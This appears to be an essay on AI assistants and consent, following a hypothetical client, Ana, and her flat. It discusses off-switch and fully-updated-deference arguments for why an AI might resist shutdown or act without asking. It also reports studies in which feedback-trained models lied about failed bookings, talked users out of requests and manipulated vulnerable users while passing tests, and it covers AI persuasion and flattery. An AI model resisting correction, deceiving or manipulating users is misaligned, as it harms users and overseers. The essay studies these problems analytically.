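The calculation assumed that Ana's answers always match what she wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice answers perfectly, she says yes nine times in ten, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more than booking without asking. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking, even though asking takes no time or effort.

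The same happens to Ana's assistant at a probability of 99 per cent. It would ask her if her answers were perfect, but not if it thought 5 per cent of them were wrong. At a probability of 95 per cent, it would keep asking unless it expected about a third of her answers to be wrong. Answers can be wrong because the assistant mishears them or because people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. Neth thinks lying is harder to fix than mishearing, and that a capable AI would have to allow for it to understand people at all.

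Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the off-switch game that shows what pulls in each direction. It assumes that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how strongly the human's permission depends on U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if the result is positive. As it learns more about her, σ² shrinks towards zero, and the benefit of waiting shrinks with it. If she sometimes overrules the robot by mistake, the expected loss from waiting remains.

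They illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery on her own. The car should not offer her a large red off switch. That seems right, but the formula gives the same result for a competent adult who makes as many mistakes. An incentive to wait that depends only on accuracy can't reflect the fact that Ana is entitled to make a bad decision about her own flat, while the toddler is not entitled to stop the car on a motorway.

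Later work has generalised the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee this.

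Neth also questions whether machines will always have reason to learn. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a decision-maker should never expect free information to make her worse off, but the proof assumes that she maximises expected value and is certain to update her beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation in many realistic cases. A machine that allowed for mistakes in its own updating could therefore sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information.

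### An answer as information

Ana's yes changes what the assistant may do, but in an assistance game it matters only because it changes the assistant's estimate of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the human's rewards. So if the assistant becomes 99.9 per cent confident about what Ana wants by reading her messages, it can act just as it would if it had become equally confident by talking to her. Designers could avoid this by making the rewards depend on whether she had said yes, but the basic model doesn't require them to.

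The assistant may even have a reason to avoid asking. Suppose Ana keeps a private diary that would reveal her wishes as reliably as her answer would, and reading it lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1. At 95 per cent, reading the diary is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.0, so the assistant reads the diary. The off-switch game excludes this by making the human's decision the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources were available, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

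An assistant that treats a refusal as more evidence may even act against it. Neth distinguishes between deferring to a person, which means doing what they decide, and using their answer as evidence for the assistant's own choice. Suppose the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that Ana wants to sell her flat and believes 2 per cent of answers are wrong. If she hears about the plan and says no, its estimate falls only to about 95 per cent. Selling is still worth about 4.9, so an assistant that only learns from her answer would sell the flat anyway.

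Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a related argument about very capable AI. Suppose a machine lets people shut it down because it thinks they know more than it does about what it should aim for. It would do better to avoid shutdown, learn all it can by watching them, and then pursue the aim itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A machine that foresaw this could resist shutdown from the start.

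Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which made it to criticise the approach that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley favours. One defender of assistance games replies that the danger comes from mistaken starting assumptions. On this view, if the machine has considered the true reward function and weighed the evidence properly, it is right that shutting it down would leave people worse off. Critics respond that they wanted deference as protection in case the machine's starting assumptions were wrong. The critics have good reason to want that protection, because behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes.

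Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supports the critics with examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will obey under certain conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows everything the human has observed. The second condition often fails for Ana, who sees things her assistant doesn't, such as her neighbour's face when she mentions moving.

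### Keeping the machine uncertain

If certainty removes the reason to ask, designers could stop the assistant from becoming certain, for example by capping its estimate at 99 per cent until it asks. With the numbers above, the average loss it expects from unwanted sales would then be 1, more than the 0.5 lost by asking, so it would always ask about the flat.

That protection depends on how inconvenient it is to ask. If Ana were on a long flight and the inconvenience of reaching her were 2, the capped assistant would sell without asking. To choose the cap, the designers would have to guess the stakes of every future decision and the inconvenience of asking about it. The cap would also make the assistant worse at its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty makes it less valuable, especially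 if it has many actions to choose from. An assistant that doubted everything it knew about Ana would be bad at deciding which flats to show her.

The uncertainty must also be resolvable. Arbital points out that a machine with unresolvable doubts would average over the possibilities and act on the result. If Ana's yes left the assistant as unsure as before, it would lose 0.5 by asking and gain nothing. To give it a reason to ask, the designers would have to build it so that her answer can settle the question when her messages and diary can't.

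*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines machines that score options on several values separately and do not have to rank every pair. Such a machine acts only when one option is clearly better, and otherwise stays undecided. According to the paper, it will probably defer more often than a machine with one value, because several values are harder to estimate. This would suit Ana if moving were better for seeing her daughter but worse for her friendship with her neighbour. But if the machine is completely certain and the human makes mistakes, deferring is still always worse.

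### Valuing being asked

Another approach is to count an unauthorised sale as bad in itself, for example by subtracting 20 whenever the assistant sells without asking. Then, even if the assistant were certain that Ana wanted to sell, selling without asking would be worth −10 and asking would be worth 9.5.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers some support for this, arguing that an agent that cares about human preferences will probably also care whether it has tried to avoid an order expressing them. Even if the same flat would sell at the same price either way, it can still matter that the assistant ignored Ana. The argument applies most directly once she has given an order, whereas the penalty would also cover cases where she never had a chance to give one.

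A large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty for acting without permission. Suppose a buyer makes an extraordinary offer for Ana's home that expires before she wakes, so that selling is worth 40 if she wants to sell. An assistant that is 99.9 per cent sure she does would expect 19.9 from selling, even after the penalty, and would sell without asking her. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 would prevent that, but if the designers applied it to every decision, the assistant would also let her kitchen flood rather than call a plumber without permission.

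The assistant could learn the right penalty from Ana. Some people argue that respect for autonomy requires nothing more. If she values having the final say, a good preference-learner will discover that, and if she doesn't, nobody should impose it on her. This is appealing for groceries, since many people would rather not be asked about them. For the flat, asking permission is supposed to protect Ana in case the assistant has misread her, but an assistant that has misread her may also have misread how much she minds being left out.

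Valuing autonomy also differs from respecting each person's say. Suppose the assistant could prevent the unauthorised sale of five other flats in Ana's building by selling hers without asking. If it tried to minimise unauthorised sales, it would sell her flat. Someone who thinks consent is a power that belongs to Ana will object that the other five owners' interests do not give the assistant her permission.

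### Consent as a constraint

Designers could instead make consent a limit on what the assistant may consider doing. It would first work out which acts Ana had permitted or didn't need to permit, then choose the best of those. Its estimate of what she wants could change how it ranked those acts, but could never add a sale to them. Even if it were certain she wanted to sell, it would have to ask first.

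The assistant would still have to estimate whether Ana had said yes and what she meant. No microphone is perfect, so an assistant that required certainty would never act. But the estimate would be about something she had done, and evidence that she dreams of living by the sea would not count towards it. Carey suggests designing systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part works correctly, even if the rest of the system's assumptions are wrong. In Ana's case, that part might withhold her signature unless it had a record of her approving that particular sale. Carey also warns that simple attempts to get such guarantees run into difficulties.

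The constraint has a drawback when the assistant can't reach her. With the original numbers, an assistant that was 95 per cent sure and couldn't ask would expect to gain 4.5 by selling, but the constraint makes it give that up. Across a hundred people like Ana, 95 would each miss a gain of 10 and five would each be spared a loss of 100, so the group would be worse off by 450. That is acceptable for a home, since most owners can sell later, but the constraint would be a poor rule for a burst pipe, where waiting makes the damage worse.

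People can partly solve this problem by giving permission in advance. Ana might write, "If you can't reach me, spend up to £500 on emergency repairs," which would be actual consent with a clear scope. For unforeseen emergencies, designers could let the assistant act on predicted consent when delay would cause serious harm. This exception would have to be narrow, or an assistant biased towards selling could treat every expiring offer as an emergency.

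Philosophers disagree about whether such rules make AI safer overall. Some argue that training systems to obey a few absolute constraints would have considerable safety advantages, even if it didn't solve every problem. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems built to follow duties may pose safety risks, and that making them safe should take priority over making them moral. A rule about consent can't be the only rule, because hiding the damp from buyers would be unacceptable even if Ana permitted it. Under the rule, the assistant would also have a strong reason to get Ana to say yes, including by influencing her answer.

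### A robot that waits for consent

In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a machine whose help would be based on consent from the start, as an alternative to working out what people value and then optimising it. He imagines a golem that hates every moment of its life but sincerely believes it wants to keep living. If it thought for long enough, it might realise it wanted to die. Demski says that someone who respected the golem's autonomy might talk to it about what it wants, but would not kill it or set out to change its mind.

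His robot sits in its owner's house and does nothing until it is confident that she wants it to act and understands the consequences. The instruction booklet suggests that she begin by agreeing to discuss what her commands mean. Otherwise the robot may not ask her to clarify them or explain why it hasn't acted. If she invites it to discuss how they could work together, it can suggest ways to help, but it will not pry into her private life to learn her values faster. It is also careful about what it infers, since there may be things she doesn't want it to know. An assistant built this way would not read Ana's diary just because that was easier than asking her.

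Demski does not require explicit consent for everything. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in her coffee may add it without asking, because she can reasonably expect this when she asks for coffee. A robot that needed approval for every arm movement would be useless. He suggests requiring more confidence for more important decisions, so in practice the robot would need an explicit yes for anything that mattered.

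Understanding the consequences is harder to define. A robot that walks to the shop for bananas slightly disturbs the air, which may eventually change where hurricanes strike. Its owner can consent to the errand without knowing this. But if the robot chose its steps so that the hurricanes would cause an economic collapse, it would need separate consent for that. Demski has no precise rule for which consequences count. He also admits that his approach faces most of the difficulties of learning values, because the robot must infer both what a person believes and what she wants. The approach might also not help much with children, since a baby cannot consent to a nappy change.

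One commenter thinks the idea could still be useful because informed consent is less complex than human values as a whole, so a machine might learn it well enough to behave safely. The machine would be less helpful than one that had learned all of a person's values correctly, but it would do less harm if it had learned those values badly.

In reply to another commenter, Demski roughly defines informed consent as wanting an act and understanding what will happen if the AI does it. This definition gives up much of what makes the sketch attractive. Ana could want the assistant to sell and understand exactly what would happen, but still be waiting to tell her neighbour before she permits it. By the rough definition she has already consented, so an assistant that could infer this would be free to sell. To avoid this, the assistant would need to look for an act of permission and use what she wants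 only to interpret that act.

Alignment researchers seem to have written little about this. JenniferRM's *Consent*, an index of AI Alignment Forum posts that was last updated in March 2026, lists only three, including Demski's.

### What the machine would have to check

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) criticizes AI researchers for using consent without giving machines a way to represent or reason about it. He proposes three groups of criteria, based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what makes communication valid. Consent is objectively valid if it meets public standards, subjectively valid if the person is in the right state of mind, and practically valid if the social setting allows it.

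| Kind of validity | What Singh requires | What it would mean for Ana's yes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Others can observe the consent, and nobody coerced it | She told the assistant to sell, and nobody had threatened her |
| Subjective | The person is mentally fit, means to consent, is paying attention and has true beliefs about the relevant facts | She was awake, knew she was approving a sale and knew when she would have to leave |
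| Practical | The rules allow her to consent, and the party seeking consent neither dominates nor misleads her | She is legally able to sell, can refuse without the provider punishing her, and has had honest answers |

Singh hopes his criteria will settle the dispute over whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, because they require both. His standard is stricter than Bolinger's, which requires only communication. It would rule out a sale if Ana had tapped "yes" while thinking about something else, or if she had made up her mind but told nobody. Someone who thinks consent is purely mental would reject the second result, so Singh takes a position in the dispute more than he resolves it. The stricter standard seems safer for a machine that handles people's homes.

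The criteria would also give an AI steps to take besides estimating what Ana wants. Before selling, it could check that she had agreed and had seen the moving date, and ask again if she had answered at two in the morning. Singh calls for methods to verify that a system obtains consent where it needs to and respects a refusal, and for ways of asking that are explicit without being tedious, but he does not supply them. Software can easily record that Ana tapped a button and is over 18, but it is much harder to tell whether she was paying attention or felt able to say no.

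## Can an AI ask for consent without shaping the answer?

Suppose Ana's AI assistant may sell her flat only if she says yes, and it knows her well enough to predict her answer to each way of asking. It drafts two accurate messages. In both, it tells her that an agent values her flat at £310,000 and asks whether to put it on the market. In the first, it also mentions that a two-bedroom flat with a lift has come up in her daughter's street, and that she has travelled there nine times this year. In the second, it mentions instead that selling would mean leaving her neighbour of thirty years, and that her doctor thinks physiotherapy would help with the stairs. If Ana would say yes to the first and no to the second, the assistant determines her answer by choosing which to send.

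The AI researcher Ramana Kumar describes the general problem in *Consent across power differentials*. When one party has a lot of control over another, it can manipulate any sign that it is respecting the other's wishes, even without meaning to. Kumar imagines a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. Since the babysitter also chooses the setting, it is hard to see how the child could meaningfully choose what happens. Kumar leaves out bad intentions because he thinks the problem remains even if the babysitter loves the child.

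Consent can be valid even when it is predictable. If a friend knows that Ana will accept a cup of tea however he offers it, accepting is still her own choice. Her consent becomes questionable when her answer depends on the wording and an AI assistant chooses the wording. Her answer is then also poor evidence of what she wants, because the assistant learns from it only which message it sent.

Putting every fact into one message would not solve this, because the assistant would still have to choose their order, and Ana would stop reading a message with forty facts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences and concludes that asking about a preference is itself an intervention in it. Answering can change a preference too. After people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they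 had no strong view beforehand. If Ana says yes on Monday to a sale she had hardly thought about, she may like the idea more on Tuesday partly because she said yes.

Estate agents and doctors have always chosen their words with an answer in mind, but neither they nor any existing AI can predict every reply. How serious Kumar's problem is in practice depends on how much better an AI is than people at getting a particular answer.

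### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

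| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
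| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight paid hours of research, choice of topics, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. A debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

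In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to the canvassers and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

These results are a problem for informed consent because the AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by giving them information, which anyone seeking consent is supposed to do. Ana might feel unusually well informed after reading 37 claims in favour of selling, and some of them could be false without her noticing. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

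Still, the AI did not persuade everyone. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and Ana knows a great deal about her own home. But the participants were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and Ana has trusted her assistant for years.

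The researchers had told the AI to persuade. Ana's provider might never do that, but an assistant can also learn to influence people from how its developers train it.

### What systems learn from approval

Many developers train AI systems partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one exchange with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

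In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 of the participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI set up either to flatter them or not to. Those who were flattered rated themselves as 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's answers 9 per cent higher and trusted it more, so a company that trained its AI on their ratings would reward flattery.

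A flattering assistant would strengthen whichever mood Ana was in. If she complained about the stairs, it would agree that the flat no longer suited her, and if she said the next day that she could never leave, it would agree with that too. It would not push her towards selling in particular, but her answer would depend even more on when the assistant asked.

Training can also teach a system to steer people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to mark the assistant down for admitting the error, so it learned either to say that the booking had succeeded or to change the user's request by putting them off the trip, asking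 whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, simulated users asked for support with temptations such as drugs, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in the model. An assistant could therefore ask almost everyone for consent fairly while exploiting the few who can't say no.

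Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it supplied three-quarters of the data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked more users out of them. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. (A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it really reaches an answer.)

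All these users were language models, and the researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone asking for it, but not how often it happens in real products. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle.

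Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Sharma and colleagues say this could mean that training on immediate reactions rewards the wrong behaviour, or that some people really want to defer to an AI. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since transcripts seldom show what someone did next. But some users returned to say they regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, and the phrase "it wasn't me" came up. Many messaging apps already suggest replies. If Ana's assistant asked for her consent and suggested "Yes, go ahead" as a reply, it would have written both the request and the consent.

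### Why knowing someone's biases is more dangerous than knowing their values

An assistant that wants a yes can get one by offering Ana something she would like or by taking advantage of her weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, use a simulated video service to compare the two. Each day the service picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if she watches it to the end. Every video has five features that matter to her tastes, such as its genre, and five that work on her biases, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she watches to the end is

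P = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the tricks that work on her. A smaller distance means a closer match. The value of the video to her is 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of doing something else with her time. Only her tastes count towards this value. For example, the service might choose between these two videos:

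| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she watches it all | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good film with few tricks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| A dull film with cliffhangers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

A service designed to keep her watching picks the dull film. In the simulation, such a service with complete information about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of videos, at an average value to them of about −2.4. When the service always picked the video the user would most enjoy, users finished 46 per cent, but the videos were worth about +3 to them.

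Gorman and Armstrong also tried services that started with only half of this information, either users' tastes or their biases. Both kinds were equally good at keeping people watching, but users fared better with the first, because it could attract them only by offering things they liked. In the same way, an assistant that knew only that Ana likes dogs and morning light would have to find her a better home to make a yes more likely, whereas one that knew only that she gives in when she is tired would ask her late at night.

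The simulation partly assumes its conclusion, because its formula gives tastes and biases equal influence over what people watch but counts only tastes towards their welfare. Keeping a system from learning people's biases is also hard. The service that started with information only about users' tastes learned their biases from what they finished watching, and its choices got worse for them. An assistant also can't infer what people want from their behaviour without knowing something about their errors. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer systems to learn values directly, but when Ana tells her assistant what she values, she will often also reveal her weaknesses.

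The service's goal mattered more than how much it knew about its users. Even with complete knowledge of them, it could still have picked the videos they would enjoy most. A provider that earns a fee only if Ana sells has a reason to build an assistant that tries to get her to agree, and such an assistant becomes more dangerous the more it knows about her.

### When the assistant helped to form the preference

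Suppose instead that the assistant has advised Ana for ten years, and its advice has gradually led her to want to sell. She would now say yes to any fairly worded question, on any day. Better questions can't correct for this influence, because it changed what she wants before anyone asked.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a machine might change someone's preferences without being told to. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it does best over three or more steps by converting him. He will then be sincerely satisfied, so neither his later ratings nor his later consent will reveal a problem.

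Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people. An adaptive preference is one that someone forms in response to pressure or restricted options, like the fox in the fable who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) starts from the idea that consent is both important and suspicious. People who live under oppression sometimes agree to it, and their agreement does not always make it acceptable. Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for treating Mormon polygamy as beyond the state's reach merely because the women entered it voluntarily, without asking what had shaped their will.

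Enoch argues that a preference is less autonomous if injustice helped cause it, and that this can weaken consent based on that preference. This doesn't apply to the fox, since nobody treated him unjustly, but it does apply to a woman who stopped wanting a career because her society punished women who had one, even if she is now content.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew looks more closely at how the pressure worked. He describes a woman who offers a guest an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She is now sincerely self-denying, but it still seems wrong for the guest to take it. Pettigrew contrasts her with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once looked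 dull now look like a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective.

In his view, the difference is how much room the mechanism left for the person's own agency. Threats leave little room for someone to work out what she wants. A society that teaches only one view leaves her some room to do so, but doesn't teach her the other ways of thinking she would need. Holt was forced into parenthood, but then attended closely to it and was free to decide what to make of it.

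Three versions of Ana's ten years with the assistant show where the two views agree and differ. In one, the provider earns a fee on each sale, so the assistant shows her cheerful stories about people who moved near their children and hides the others. Both philosophers would have reason to doubt her consent. Hiding facts from a client to earn a fee is plausibly an injustice, and it also deprives her of other ways to think about moving.

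In another version, nobody is after a fee, but the assistant flatters Ana by agreeing with whatever she says. She complains about the flat more often than she praises it, and the assistant keeps agreeing until she really wants to leave. The provider may have been careless, but it is less clear that it treated her unjustly. If it didn't, Enoch's claim gives no reason to doubt her consent. Pettigrew's explanation seems to fit, because an assistant that always agrees gives her no other way to see the flat. But he applies it only to preferences formed under unjust social pressure and sets other influences aside. So neither view, as stated, covers Kumar's case of someone powerful who means well.

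It seems natural to extend Pettigrew's idea, since a person's room to make up her own mind doesn't depend on whether anyone wronged her. But adults can consent on the basis of tastes they picked up from parents and teachers, who leave young children very little room. Anyone who extends the idea has to say how much room valid consent requires.

Enoch's and Pettigrew's views lead to different conclusions if the assistant, to earn a fee, nags Ana until she agrees to spend a month in her daughter's city. She goes only to stop the nagging, but finds that she loves living there. An injustice helped cause her preference, so Enoch's claim casts doubt on her consent. On Pettigrew's view she is like Holt, and her consent counts in full. Pettigrew's answer is more convincing here, because otherwise the provider's nagging would make it harder for Ana to choose a life she has tried and likes. It would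 be less convincing if the assistant had planned every day of the month to avoid anything she might dislike.

Doubts about how Ana came to want a sale give the assistant reason not to rely on her yes, but they don't entitle it to stop her from ringing an estate agent herself. Enoch keeps his own political conclusions tentative, partly because it matters that people have the final say, even when their preferences were formed in troubling ways.

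### Which safeguards would help?

One proposal is to go by what Ana wanted before the assistant began advising her, since it can't have influenced those preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into their old preferences. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would go on showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Ana's old preferences may also be out of date, because ten years ago her daughter may have lived round the corner and the stairs may have been easy. They are still useful as a check. If they conflict with what she says now, someone should find out what changed. It would be less worrying if she had changed her mind because of her knees than because of the assistant's advice.

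Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define success for an AI when a person's preferences can change. Some definitions reward influence the person would not want, and the others are so cautious that they would have the AI do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues also consider making the system less far-sighted, so that it has no reason to spend years changing someone's mind. This helps with slow influence but can encourage other kinds. The models Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns.

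An independent adviser, such as a solicitor who earns the same whether or not Ana sells, could tell her what the assistant left out. It would be better for Ana to see the solicitor alone than to watch the solicitor argue with the assistant, because even coached champion debaters were less persuasive than the AI. Another AI could argue as persuasively as the assistant, but it might flatter her too, since Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from several companies. Her daughter could also advise her, but may badly want Ana nearby.

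Regulators or providers could also limit how an assistant persuades. In the experiments, limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies still left it as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. People also felt that they had learned less from the slower AI, a drawback when the purpose is to inform them. Labelling messages as AI-written is unlikely to be enough, because research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

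A more direct limit would be to have someone outside the company write a standard question for all home sales and require every assistant to use it. Any wording will influence Ana somewhat, but the assistant could no longer choose wording to get a particular answer. The assistant would also need a rule about timing, since it could otherwise ask her at two in the morning. The drawback is that a standard question can't begin with what matters most to Ana, such as whether the new building allows dogs.

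The assistant's ability to predict Ana's answers could also protect her. Before asking, it could predict how she would answer several fair wordings of the question. If the answers differed, it could tell her that she seems undecided and show her the considerations that lead her to each answer. Someone independent would have to choose the wordings and check the predictions, because an assistant designed to make sales could choose wordings that all led to yes.

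Waiting would weaken the effect of a persuasive conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months after they had talked to the AI. The conversations had initially shifted these participants' opinions by 12.9 points, of which only 1.9 remained. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But few buyers will wait ten months, and the survey does not show how much of the effect fades within two weeks. Ana also talks to her assistant every day, so a delay would do little good unless the assistant stopped discussing the sale during it.

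Kumar puts more weight on what happens after someone agrees. He thinks people need ways to object later, change their minds and notice things they could not have foreseen. Ana could let her flat for six months and rent near her daughter before deciding whether to sell. She would then be judging a life she had tried, which Pettigrew's view also favours. But a trial costs money, and some decisions don't allow one. An assistant that can predict her complaints might also prevent them, perhaps by arranging a visit from her grandchild on the day she would have asked to go home. Kumar suspects the only full solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, though he doubts anyone could remove the difference completely.

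For a home sale, it seems reasonable to combine a standard question, an adviser with no stake in the sale and a few weeks without the assistant raising the subject. These safeguards would be far too much for buying coffee. They are also least useful against years of gradual influence, because Ana might still give the solicitor the same answer after the assistant had avoided the subject for a month. A record of what the assistant had shown her over the years would at least let the solicitor check whether the information was slanted.

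### Respecting a no when a full yes is impossible

Some individuals can't give full consent, however carefully anyone asks. Researchers who study children usually need a parent's permission. If the child is old enough, they also ask for her assent, which is her own agreement to take part, even though she can't weigh everything an adult would. Younger children and animals can still dissent by crying, pulling away or refusing to move. Respecting dissent means stopping when they object unless there is a strong reason to go on. For example, a vet may hold a struggling dog still to give it an injection it needs, but shouldn't do so just to take a photograph.

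Dissent requires much less understanding than consent. A dog can't understand what a vaccine is for, but it can show that it wants to leave the room. Kumar includes children, animals and people with cognitive disabilities among those whose wishes the powerful mostly handle badly, and points to Donaldson and Kymlicka as writers who take the problem seriously.

Even if AI systems come to predict adults as easily as a babysitter predicts a child, Ana would still understand what it means to sell her home, and treating her as a child would take away her final say. She can keep her rights as an adult and also have the protection a child gets. The assistant would need her informed consent before acting, and it would have to stop at any sign of reluctance, even if she had already agreed.

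Powerful parties can manipulate dissent too. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained got users to turn down trips they had asked for. An assistant trained to keep objections low might never mention that Ana can still call off the sale, just as a babysitter can avoid a tantrum by taking a route that doesn't pass the playground. Ana's silence would be weak evidence of consent unless she knew that she could object and that she could tell someone other than the assistant.

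## How far does permission given to an AI agent reach?

Suppose Ana has spent a month in her daughter's city, talked to a solicitor, and decided to rent a small flat there while keeping her own. She signs the lease herself and tells her assistant, "Sort out my move." Nobody steered her, and she knows what she is asking for. But her instruction is four words long, and her assistant is an AI agent, a system that can carry out a long task using websites, accounts and other software while she does something else.

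| What the assistant does | What Ana's words settle | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Compares removal firms | Finding one is part of the job | How much she would spend |
| Sends five firms her addresses and a list of her belongings | A firm can't quote without some details | That five companies may know what she owns, and that she needs help packing because of her back |
| Signs a contract with one firm | Somebody has to move her things | That she accepts the date, the cancellation fee and the limit on claims for breakages |
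| Pays a £400 deposit | Moving costs money | That it may use her savings |
| Asks a broadband company's AI agent to connect the new flat | She will probably want the internet | That she accepts a 24-month contract |
| Advertises her sofa | Nothing | That the sofa won't fit and she won't miss it |

In the first row, the assistant fills in a detail of something she asked for. By the last row, it is making a decision she never mentioned, based on what it thinks she would like. In the broadband row, the company's agent also has to interpret what she wants, because it has only the information the assistant gave it.

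Steps that each seem harmless can also add up to something Ana would have refused. The removal firm needs her moving date, and a buyer for the sofa needs her address. If the assistant puts both in a public advertisement, it tells strangers when her flat will be empty.

### Asking about everything

The assistant could ask Ana before every action. Developers of programming agents have tried this on a large scale, because their agents can delete files or publish private code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who must constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

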